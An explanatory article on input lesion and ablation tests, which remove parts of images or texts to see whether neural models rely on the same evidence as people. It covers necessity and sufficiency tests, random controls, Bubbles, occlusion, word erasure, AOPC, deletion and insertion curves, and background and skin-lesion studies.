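# Lesion and ablation tests of whether neural models rely on the same parts of an input as humans

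## What an input lesion test is and what it can show

An input lesion test, also called input ablation, tests whether a trained neural model relies on a particular part of its input. A researcher hides or deletes that part, runs the model again without changing the model itself, and compares the new answer with the old one. If the answer changes a lot, the model relied on information in the missing part. If the answer barely changes, either the model did not use that part or it got the same information from elsewhere in the input. Researchers have run such tests on words in a text, regions of a photograph and parts of 3D shapes.

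A further question is whether the model depends on the same evidence as a person doing the same task. A system that labels photographs of cows correctly may be using the cow or the pasture behind it. Hiding the cow can show which one it uses, whereas high accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot, because the cow and the pasture appear together in them. But this experiment only tests the system. Showing that people rely on the same thing also requires evidence from people, such as their eye movements, the words they mark, or their mistakes when someone hides the same part from them.

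The word "lesion" comes from medicine, where it means damaged tissue. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. Many early insights into the function of particular brain regions came from brain damage (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018, *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*). *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that if damage to a region produces a deficit in some behaviour, the investigator assumes that the region helps to produce that behaviour.

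Computer scientists mostly apply the method to a model's own parts. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) closely follows the biological method, applying controlled damage to artificial networks instead of neural tissue. *Causal Abstraction* lists the usual techniques, which are setting a group of internal activations to zero or to their average, adding noise to them, or replacing them with activations from a different input. These lesions help to locate a computation inside the network. An input lesion damages the stimulus and leaves the network intact, so it gives evidence about which information in the stimulus the answer depends on. Input lesions have two practical advantages for comparing models with people. They require no access to a model's internals, so they work on commercial systems whose designs are secret. Experimenters can also show human volunteers the same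 damaged stimulus, such as a partly blacked-out photograph, whereas they cannot remove volunteers' neurons.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the random-removal control

A necessity test removes the parts of an input that seem important to the researcher and checks whether the model's answer changes. A sufficiency test keeps only those parts and checks whether the answer stays the same. Neither result is very informative without a random-removal control, in which the researcher removes (or keeps) an equal amount of input chosen at random, because almost any removal hurts a model's performance somewhat. A review with missing words, for example, is unusual text, and a model may respond erratically to an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training data.

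Suppose a model reads a film review and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the review is to be positive. People read the same review and mark "superb" and "loved" as their reasons for calling it positive.

| Input to the model (invented figures) | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.95 |
| Both marked words removed | 0.55 |
| Two random words removed | 0.90 |
| Only the marked words kept | 0.93 |
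| Only two random words kept | 0.50 |
| One marked word removed, either one | 0.93 |

Removing the marked words lowers the score by 0.40. Removing two random words lowers it by 0.05, which is roughly the effect of losing any two words, so about 0.35 of the first drop comes from which words were removed. A single random draw is a poor control because it might include an important word, so a real experiment would average over many draws. The sufficiency test supports the same conclusion. The score is still 0.93 with only the two marked words, but it is 0.50 with only two random words, which favors neither label.

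*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) turns these ideas into exact definitions. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the input $x$, let $S$ be the chosen parts and $S_c$ everything else. Write $f_S(x)$ for the average output when the parts in $S$ stay as they are and the researcher fills the rest with values drawn from some reference distribution. Write $f_\emptyset(x)$ for the average output when the researcher fills in everything, so that nothing of the original remains. For a single score and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

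- $S$ is sufficient if $|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$, meaning that keeping $S$ preserves the output;
- $S$ is necessary if $|f_{S_c}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon$, meaning that without $S$ the output is no more informative than if the model had received nothing.

If an empty review scores 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.1, the two marked words pass both tests, with errors of 0.02 and 0.05. But the definition of necessity is strict. If the score had fallen only to 0.75, the marked words would have failed that test, even though the model clearly uses them. Experimenters often use a looser, graded definition and report how far performance drops compared with the control. In work on text, the two standard scores are called comprehensiveness, for removal, and sufficiency.

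In the invented table, removing either "superb" or "loved" alone lowers the score by only 0.02, to 0.93, but removing both lowers it by 0.40. Someone who tested words one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The two words are redundant, because the score stays high as long as one of them remains. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* states the general point that a set of parts can be sufficient without being necessary when the rest of the input also contains important features. Ordinary language and photographs contain a lot of such redundancy, so a small drop after one removal is weak evidence that the model ignores the part.

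One way to avoid this problem is to look for parts that do well on both tests. The 2024 paper weights the sufficiency error by $\alpha$ and the necessity error by $1-\alpha$, adds them, and searches for a small set of parts with a low total. A set whose total is $\epsilon$ has a sufficiency error of at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and a necessity error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$. With equal weights, the marked pair in the review has a total of 0.035, so neither error exceeds 0.07.

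Putting the two tests together gives four possible outcomes.

| Does the answer fail without the parts? | Does it survive on the parts alone? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: necessary | Yes: sufficient | The parts carry the information behind the answer, and nothing else in the input can replace them. "Superb" and "loved" as a pair are an example. |
| Yes: necessary | No: not sufficient | The model needs these parts together with something outside them, as with the "not" in "not bad at all". |
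| No: not necessary | Yes: sufficient | The parts are enough, but so is what remains. This is the mark of redundancy. |
| No: not necessary | No: not sufficient | The parts may be irrelevant, or they may be one contribution among several. |

A model may still use parts of the input that fall in the bottom row. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it has any two of three clues. It still answers correctly when one clue is removed, but fails when given only one, so all three clues fall in the bottom row even though the model uses each of them.

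### How researchers record the evidence people use

In the invented review, people marked two words. A human evidence map is any record, like this one, of which parts of an input people use. Different methods of making these maps measure different things.

Eye tracking depends least on what people say about themselves. A camera follows the gaze as it pauses (a fixation) and jumps (a saccade), and the eye takes in no visual information during the jumps. In reading studies, researchers convert the recording into measures for each word, such as the length of the first fixation, the total reading time, or the proportion of readers who looked at the word at all. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC DATASET*, tracked the gaze of 24 people as they read and compared answers from language models. They note that the equipment is expensive and that gaze data raise privacy concerns.

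For photographs, gaze tracking produces a heatmap. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked 49 students looking at 200 photographs, weighted each gaze position by how long it lasted, and smoothed the result. One group described the scene; the other picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. Two people doing the same task agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 for describing the scene and 0.27 for the other task (1 would be identical ordering, 0 no relation), so one viewer's heatmap is only a rough guide to another's. The group averages for the two tasks correlated at 0.66 on the same photograph, so gaze also depends on the task. A deeper limitation is that people look around to find out what matters, so some of the places they look at turn out to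 be useless.

Marked rationales, the words a person highlights as the reason for a label, come closer to evidence. They record what the person, on reflection, thinks justifies the answer, which may differ from what produced it. They can also be incomplete when the text is redundant. A reader who has marked "superb" may see no need to mark other words of praise, and a model deprived of the marked words will then still perform well using the unmarked ones.

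Clicking on image regions is the visual equivalent. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed experts in art and design photographs with a label for their composition, such as "diagonal" or "pattern". A click revealed candidate regions that a segmentation program had already outlined, and the expert selected or redrew the ones that explained the label. Three experts worked on each of 1,327 photograph-label pairs. Their selections overlapped by 0.74 on average on the Dice scale, where 1 means identical regions and 0 means no overlap. The overlap ranged from 0.95 for "rule of thirds" (an off-centre subject) to 0.53 for "pattern". Some of the differences are not real disagreements, as when one expert marks a horizon by selecting the sky and another by selecting the ground. When the same photograph carried two different labels,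 the regions for the two labels overlapped by only 0.37, so a map of "the important regions" is meaningless unless it specifies what they are important for. All the experts started from the same machine-made candidates, which may have biased their selections in the same way.

A fourth method has people reveal the parts of an image they need to answer a question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues gave people a question about a blurred photograph and let them sharpen regions by scrubbing with the mouse. The team tested three versions. In the first, people did not know the answer and sometimes stopped too early, counting two players and never uncovering the third. The second version gave them the answer and asked them to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. The third also showed them the original sharp photograph.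 New volunteers then answered from the partly sharpened pictures alone and scored 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% for the three versions, against 80.0% with the original photographs. The team adopted the second version.

That check is a sufficiency test with people as the subjects, and it gives these maps stronger support than a record of gaze or clicks alone. It does not show that the regions they mark are necessary. Das and colleagues point out that any larger region containing a sufficient one is also sufficient, and that a person can probably still answer with random pixels blacked out, so it is unclear what a "necessary" map would be at the level of pixels.

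An object outline records where an object or a part is. It can be made with no observer, or with only the person who draws it. Treating it as evidence of what people use assumes that they rely on the object and not its surroundings. That assumption is plausible when the task is to name a chair, but less so when it is to guess what room the chair is in.

### Three designs and their conclusions

The simplest way to use a human attention map is to compare it with a map of the model's attention weights, the numbers by which a model scales the parts of its input when combining them. Das and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.25 between the models and people, against 0.62 between one person and another. A generic map of where people's eyes tend to go, made without reference to the question, reached 0.50, and a plain blob in the middle of the frame reached 0.46, since people tend to ask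 about whatever is at the centre. Overlap can therefore be easy to achieve, and it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the regions where its weights are high. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) accordingly treats agreement with human marks and faithfulness to the model as separate qualities, each with its own measures. Only removing parts of the input tests the dependence, and researchers have combined removal with human data in three ways.

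In design A, the researcher removes the parts of the input that the model ranks as important. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) presents a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) with a component that directs attention to regions of the image at each step of its reasoning. The model answered 83.8% of questions correctly on a test of fine visual detail. Masking randomly chosen regions lowered its accuracy to 77.7%, while masking the same number of regions from the top of its own attention map lowered it to 36.5%. The gap is good evidence that the attention map picks out regions the model needs. Design A alone cannot show whether people rely on the same regions. The experiment involved no human data, and the figures could be the same if the model were relying on a watermark that no person would notice.

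Design B removes the parts of the model's input that people rank as important. Dadras and colleagues removed the experts' regions from photographs and tested the altered images on a separate network that they had trained to recognise composition labels. When they blurred the regions, the network's raw score for the correct label fell by 1.02, compared with 0.16 for random regions of equal area. When they filled the regions with the average colour, the drops were 2.03 and 0.38. The network therefore relies on what the experts chose. But removing regions proposed by another trained network, which matched the experts' choices only moderately (0.60 on the Dice scale), caused even larger drops of 1.16 with blurring and 2.80 with the average colour. Size may explain some of this difference, because proposals that cover too much remove more of the picture, and the random control matched only the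 area of the experts' regions. The team concludes that the regions that affect the network and those that people select are "related but not interchangeable".

*ShapeGlot* (Achlioptas, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses a fuller version of design B, with both tests and both controls. Pairs of people played a game in which one described a chair so that the other could pick it out from three. A neural "listener" then played the second role. The team took descriptions that mentioned exactly one part, such as the back or the legs, and used existing outlines of chair parts to edit all three chairs. With intact chairs, the listener's accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

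| | That part removed | Only that part kept |
|---|---|---|
| The part the speaker mentioned | 42.8% | 66.8% |
| Another part, chosen at random | 67.0% | 38.8% |

Achlioptas and colleagues call the mentioned part both necessary and sufficient for the listener, which is fair as a matter of degree. With only the mentioned part, the listener scores 66.8%, about the same as with a random part missing but some ten points below its score on intact input. The human evidence is what speakers chose to name. This is reasonable evidence that they found the part useful, but it doesn't show how human listeners would do with the same part missing. In general, design B accepts the human map without testing it. It shows that a model relies on what people marked, but not that the model relies on nothing else or that people would fail without it.

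Design C gives people and models the same damaged input and compares how each is affected. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) took 200 images and covered about a third of each with a soft-edged black window, in three different positions. Sixty people, each seeing only one version of any image, and nine vision-language models released between 2017 and 2025 described the masked images. The researchers took a low similarity in meaning between descriptions of the masked and whole image as a sign that the hidden part mattered. For each image, they correlated a model's similarity scores across the three mask positions with people's scores. They counted a mismatch when that correlation fell two standard deviations below the usual agreement among people.

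The newest models had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing objects, but they still sometimes relied on different regions from people. These mismatches harmed the descriptions less than missed or misnamed objects did. Averaged over all the models, similarity to the best human description was 0.71 where there was no error, 0.56 where there was a mismatch, and about 0.40 where the model had missed or misnamed an object. A model can evidently reach a fairly human answer from evidence that people would not have used, so accuracy is a poor substitute for a lesion test.

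Design C is the only one of the three that measures human reliance and model reliance by the same operation, but it requires more volunteers, because each damaged version needs new people who have not seen the original. This tends to keep the lesions coarse. This experiment used three positions per image, so each correlation is calculated from only three positions, and a third of a photograph can hold several people and most of the furniture. A model and a person who both do worse when the same third is blacked out may have been using different things inside it.

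## The first removal tests on images and text, 2001 to 2018

The earliest of these tests was run on people. In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) studied which parts of a picture people use to answer a question about it. Most research on recognition around 2000 concerned how memory stores faces and objects, which nobody can observe directly. Their method hides the picture behind a grey mask with a few soft-edged round openings, called bubbles, in random places. Over many trials, people answer correctly more often when the openings are in some places than in others.

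### Bubbles

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied the method to 45 students and photographs of ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group named the person, another said whether the face was male or female, and a third said whether it was expressive. The procedure had five steps:

1. Participants learn the faces until they can identify all of them twice in a row.
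2. A program splits a photograph into six layers, from coarse shading to fine detail. It keeps the coarsest as a constant background, opens bubbles at random in the other five, and adds the layers together.
3. The participant answers from what is visible.
4. The program sets the number of bubbles so that the participant is right about 75% of the time.
5. For each spot $s$ in each layer, the program adds up the masks from the correct trials and divides by the sum of all the masks.

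If $W_t(s)$ is how open the mask was at spot $s$ on trial $t$, the last step gives

$$P(s) = \frac{\sum_{t\ \text{correct}} W_t(s)}{\sum_{\text{all}\ t} W_t(s)}$$

If every spot were equally useful, $P(s)$ would be about 0.75 everywhere. Suppose a spot over one eye was fully open on 200 trials and the participant was right on 170 of them. Then $P(s)$ for that spot is 0.85, so seeing it helped.

Participants needed 33 bubbles on average to name the person, 20 to judge the sex and 15 to judge the expression. In the layer of finest detail, they used the eyes, mouth and chin to name the person, mainly one eye to judge the sex, and the mouth to judge the expression.

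Hiding parts of an image gives stronger evidence of reliance than recording gaze, because it connects what people could see with whether they answered correctly. It also separates the evidence people use from the evidence available to them. Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns (2004), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash*, showed each of ten people 5,100 partly hidden faces. Most relied on the eyes, and relied on them more with practice. A matching program with perfect knowledge of the same faces also used the eyes, but it got more information from the sides of the face, which people used much less. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) ran the test on pigeons and found that the features the birds used overlapped with those used by Gosselin and Schyns's human observers.

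Gosselin and Schyns checked their maps with a sufficiency test, in which people identified faces about as well from the helpful parts alone as from the whole face, and much worse from the unhelpful parts. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, found this inconclusive because the experimenters had equalised the total contrast of the pictures, which made the helpful parts stand out more when shown alone. Redundancy was a greater problem, since someone who normally uses one of several equally good features may use whichever one is visible, and the map will then show them all.

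A bubbles map can show what people are able to use when most of the input is missing, which may not be what they use when it is all there. Murray and Gold demonstrated this with a pattern of four clipped circles that observers had to judge as "fat" or "thin". In an earlier experiment that showed the whole pattern under visual noise, all three observers had used a single circle when the circles did not line up into a square. Three new observers who saw the same kind of pattern through bubbles used two or three circles. Gosselin and Schyns defended the method, but Murray and Gold maintained in their *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004) that it was still unclear what the method measured. The same doubt applies to any test that removes most of a neural model's input.

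### The sliding grey square

Occlusion does the reverse, hiding one patch of the picture and leaving the rest visible. *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* applies both methods to a network that recognises facial expressions, and describes the methods as addressing essentially the same question.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier was recognising the object or just its surroundings. The year before, a convolutional network had an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet photo-labelling test, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Such networks pass an image through successive layers of learned filters, and researchers had little idea why they worked so well.

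Zeiler and Fergus covered the top left corner of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network and recorded the probability it gave to the correct class. They repeated this as they moved the square across the photograph in fixed steps, row by row. In a map of these probabilities by position, the low areas mark the parts of the photograph the network relied on. They also recorded the most probable label at each position, and the activity of the feature map (the responses of one learned filter across the image) that had responded most strongly to the intact photograph.

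They showed the results for three photographs. In the first, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network classified the image as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In the other two, the strongest feature map was a poor guide to what the classification depended on. In one, it responded to lettering on a car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In the other, it responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

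Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". A grey square of the same size covered each part of the picture in turn, and the probability fell only at some positions, so the mere presence of a square is unlikely to explain the fall. But three photographs are too few to establish how a network treats a thousand classes. The test is also biased against finding that surroundings matter. A small square can hide a dog's face completely, but it leaves most of a lawn visible wherever it is placed, so a network that relied on grass might show no drop.

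In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus masked the left eye, right eye or nose in five photographs of dogs, and masked random parts as an early control. They measured how much the resulting change in the network's internal features varied from one dog to another. In the fifth layer, this variation was 0.067 to 0.079 for the three facial parts and 0.107 for random parts. The network apparently treated one dog's eye as the counterpart of another's, though the comparison measured only its features and not its answers.

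### Erasing words

Words make convenient units for removal. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased them one at a time from sentences in film reviews and measured the effect on three networks trained to judge sentiment. For a sentence $e$, let $S(e) = -\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. $S$ is zero when the network is certain of the correct label, and it grows as the probability falls. Let $S(e,\neg w)$ be the same quantity after the word $w$ has gone. The importance of $w$ is the average relative change over the set $E$ of test sentences that contain it:

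$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{S(e,\neg w) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

Li and colleagues write the two terms in the numerator in the opposite order, but important words have positive scores in their tables, as they do here.

Dividing by $S(e)$ can give huge scores to words in sentences that the network already classifies with high confidence. A word scores about 9.5 if erasing it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, but only about 0.8 if erasing it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, which is a larger drop. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate of the three networks, 32 in the second and 3.3 in the simplest. Li and colleagues took such differences to mean that the better networks were more sensitive to sentiment words, but some of the gap may reflect greater confidence.

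A score below zero means that removing the word helped the model. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Erasing these words showed that the network treated them as signs of a bad review, whereas a person would interpret them correctly from context.

To get round redundancy, Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. If $D$ is the set of removed words, $L_e$ the network's label for the full text and $L_{e-D}$ its label for what remains, the problem is

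$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

Trying every combination of words is possible only for short texts, since a 120-word review has $2^{120}$ subsets. The team therefore trained a second network by trial and error to decide, word by word, what to remove. If the label changed, the network received a reward of $1/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of words removed, and otherwise it received nothing. Removing two words therefore brought twice the reward of removing four. A further term penalised switching between keeping and removing within a sentence, which favoured removing whole phrases. The team kept the sentiment model fixed.

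Li and colleagues tried this search on hotel reviews with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for rooms, service, location and value. It often picked out phrases about the aspect being rated. For one type of model, the search had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects, so they judged that model inferior. They based this judgement on reading sample reviews and did not count how often the removed words matched words that people had marked. A model that needs more removals could also be using more of the evidence in the review, which is not obviously a fault.

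Another of their experiments shows that a trained model can rely on information its task does not require. Networks usually receive each word as a list of numbers. With one common set of word lists, called GloVe, a single number in the list dominated the importance scores on almost every task. When the team removed that number and retrained the network, accuracy at labelling parts of speech went from 0.912 to 0.915, and a different number became dominant.

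### Removing regions in order of importance

By 2015 there were several ways to make a heatmap, a picture of which pixels mattered to a network, and researchers mostly judged heatmaps by eye. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted an objective measure. They reasoned that if a heatmap ranks regions correctly, removing the highest-ranked regions first should make the network's score fall quickly. They called this highest-first removal "most relevant first".

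Let $x^{(0)}$ be the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals and $f$ the network's score for the class it originally predicted. The measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} \left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all test images, and $L$ is the number of removals. AOPC is the average drop in score over all steps, including step zero, where the drop is always zero.

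Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, and the network's score changes as follows.

| Share removed (invented scores) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Random order, averaged over many draws | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The highest-first drops are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. They add up to 2.50, and dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 0.50. The random drops add up to 1.65, which gives an AOPC of 0.33, 0.17 lower than the ranking's. If the experimenter had stopped after two removals, the AOPCs would have been 0.33 and 0.12, so AOPC values are comparable only between tests that stop at the same point.

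Samek and colleagues divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and removed squares by replacing them with random pixel values. They removed 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated this ten times to even out the noise. Using 5,040 images from each of three collections, they compared removal orders based on three kinds of heatmap with a random order. Sensitivity maps show how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Deconvolution maps, from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, trace activity back through the layers to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which members of the same team had helped to develop, divides the entire final score among the pixels.

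LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On one collection of scenes, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Without the random baseline, their falling curve could have been mistaken for a modest success. The gaps between the heatmaps and the random order were much smaller for cluttered scenes than for photographs of objects. Samek and colleagues attributed this to scenes having evidence almost everywhere.

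They said that a heatmap shows what matters to the classifier and need not match human intuition. But they also praised a heatmap of a handwritten "3" for matching intuition well, and they compared sample heatmaps by eye to support their quantitative results.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) added a test that restores pixels to the earlier kind that removes them. Its deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, from most to least important, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is smaller when the probability falls faster. In the four-region example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.375 for the highest-first order and about 0.59 for the random order. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original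 pixels in the same order. A larger area is better in this test because the probability should rise quickly. Deletion is close to a necessity test and insertion to a sufficiency test, each repeated for pixel sets of many sizes.

The two tests use different replacement values. Restoring an oval patch on a plain background might lead the network to classify the image as a balloon, and a blurred background reduces such errors. Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from what surrounds it. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that in deletion "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This differs from aiming to remove evidence, because an odd-looking image can also fool a classifier.

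The ranking method they were testing, also called RISE, resembles Bubbles, with a network in place of the person. It runs the network on thousands of copies of an image, each with random parts blacked out by a mask, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. They compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet photographs: a sliding square like Zeiler and Fergus's; Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps using gradients; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

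| Ranking method, tested on the ResNet50 network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on a second network. But the comparison didn't include removing pixels in random order, so it's unclear how much of the fall any order would have produced. RISE may have had an advantage in the deletion test, because it builds its maps by blacking out pixels, which is also how the test removes them.

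*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the deletion curve favours sharp maps that pick out a few crucial regions, while the insertion curve favours more spread-out maps that also include secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion, partly because insertion starts from an image far from the original. This preference isn't entirely disinterested, since the paper's own ranking method does best on deletion and RISE does best on insertion, but the point about sharpness holds for any ranking.

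At the time, researchers generally read a fast fall in the score as proof that a ranking was right. Samek and colleagues called a large AOPC a good measure of an informative heatmap, and Petsiuk and colleagues took a small deletion area to indicate a more causal explanation. A fast fall shows that the top-ranked regions matter more to the score than others when removed in that particular way, but not that the whole order is correct. A correct order can also produce a slow initial fall. In the invented film review, removing "superb" lowers the score by only 0.02 unless "loved" is removed too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that later evaluations on the same benchmarks found different methods to be the most faithful to the model. They conclude that every ranking method relies on assumptions.

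Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately used no human judgments in their two curves. If a network recognises a car partly from the road, a test that scores maps by how well they match a human outline of the car will give a lower score to a map that correctly includes the road. For completeness, they also ran a "pointing game", which counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. RISE scored 88.9% with ResNet50 on one set of photographs, slightly below the best competing method's 90.6%. They warned that a good score in this game might have little to do with what caused the network's answer.

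Researchers more often looked at a few maps and judged them sensible than made such counts. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, a 2017 exception, used Bubbles to find which parts of 3D objects people relied on to tell them apart, and gave the same set of images to the image classifier AlexNet. People relied on a few features of each object, but these mostly differed from person to person, so there was no single human map for the network to match.

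## Removing the object or the whole image, from 2016

Some removal tests take away all the evidence a person would need, such as the object in a photograph, and check whether a network can still answer correctly. If a new network trained on the damaged images does well, the rest of the image carries information about the answer. But that network had nothing else to learn from, so its success doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses the same information. To test that, the researcher has to give damaged images to a network already trained on whole ones.

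Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the objects in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. A network they trained on the remaining backgrounds named the missing object correctly 14.41% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. A network of the same design that they trained on whole photographs scored 3.83% on the same backgrounds. Backgrounds evidently contain a good deal of information about objects, and the network trained on whole photographs used little of it in this test. Its low score isn't conclusive, though, because its training images contained no large black rectangles, and the rectangles may have disrupted its use of the background.

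### Objects and backgrounds in photographs

Many ImageNet photographs come with boxes marking where the object is. Zhu and colleagues filled the boxes with black to make a background set, and cropped the photographs to the boxes to make an object set. They trained separate AlexNet classifiers on the background set, the object set and the whole photographs, and tested each one on all three.

| AlexNet trained on | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
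|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The network trained on whole photographs lost about 7 points without the background and 54 without the object, so it relied mainly on the object. The network trained on objects fell from 60.82% to 33.42% when the background was restored, apparently because it had never been trained to ignore surroundings. The background-trained network's score of 14.41% probably understates how useful backgrounds are for recognition, because some test photographs were almost entirely black once the object was removed. On an easier version with 127 classes, that network did better than human volunteers, who had no comparable training on backgrounds.

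Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, pointed out that large black rectangles bias the test, partly because a rectangle's size is a clue to what it covers. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and filled the hole left by the object with a repeated strip of the surrounding background. In another test, which leaves no hole, they cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects what is in the background. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap.

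| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Backgrounds only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Guessing would score about 11%. Networks that the team trained on backgrounds alone scored roughly 40% to 50%. The nine-class network in the table scored 43.6% on backgrounds even though it was trained only on whole photographs, so it did use information in the backgrounds. The two networks in the table are equally accurate on whole photographs but differ greatly in how much they rely on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of this difference.

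They also report that about 35% of test images "require" their backgrounds, meaning that the network labels the whole photograph correctly but fails when the object appears on a random background. This probably overstates how many images need their backgrounds, because a random background adds misleading evidence as well as removing helpful evidence. The pasting itself also does some damage. Even on backgrounds of the right class, the nine-class network was 6.4 points less accurate than on whole photographs. They also found that 87.5% of objects had some background that made the network name the background's class instead. Because this figure comes from searching for the worst case, it shows that the network is vulnerable, but not how often ordinary backgrounds mislead it.

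Using the background isn't necessarily a mistake. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, and may need it when an object is blurred. They trained another network on objects with random backgrounds, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone dropped to about 15%. This network was 17.3 points better than an ordinary one when the background was random, but worse on ordinary photographs. One would expect this if backgrounds are real evidence, since fish tend to be in water. Researchers still use tests of this kind. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white or noise backgrounds to control for the scene's influence.

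### Medical images without the diseased part

In medicine it's easier to say which context is legitimate, because doctors know where the signs of a disease appear. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to classify close-up photographs of skin lesions, including melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They removed the evidence in three steps and trained a separate network on each version:

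1. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible.
2. They covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the shape of its border but still gave away its size.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to cover about 70% of the picture, which hid the size as well.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Performance fell at each step, but even the networks trained on the third version exceeded 0.67, the AUC of 157 German dermatologists in an earlier study. A network trained on completely black images scored 0.5, so the procedure wasn't revealing the answers.

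The comparison with dermatologists is weak because they judged only 100 images, drawn at random from one of the two collections that Bissoto and colleagues used. The other collection was a teaching atlas with many clear-cut cases, on which a standard seven-point checklist reaches 0.917. The comparison with guessing still shows that the skin around a lesion, or something else in the picture, contains information about the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues suspected traces of how the photographs were taken, such as ink marks, rulers, gel bubbles and dark corners, but did not establish which.

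Since they retrained the network for every version, these results don't show what a network trained on whole images uses. Another of their experiments, which comes a little closer to showing this, gave networks maps of the features that dermatologists look for. These networks did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin, and adding the maps to whole images brought no improvement. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) similarly found that masks preserving the shape of the lesion gave no better accuracy than images with the lesion hidden.

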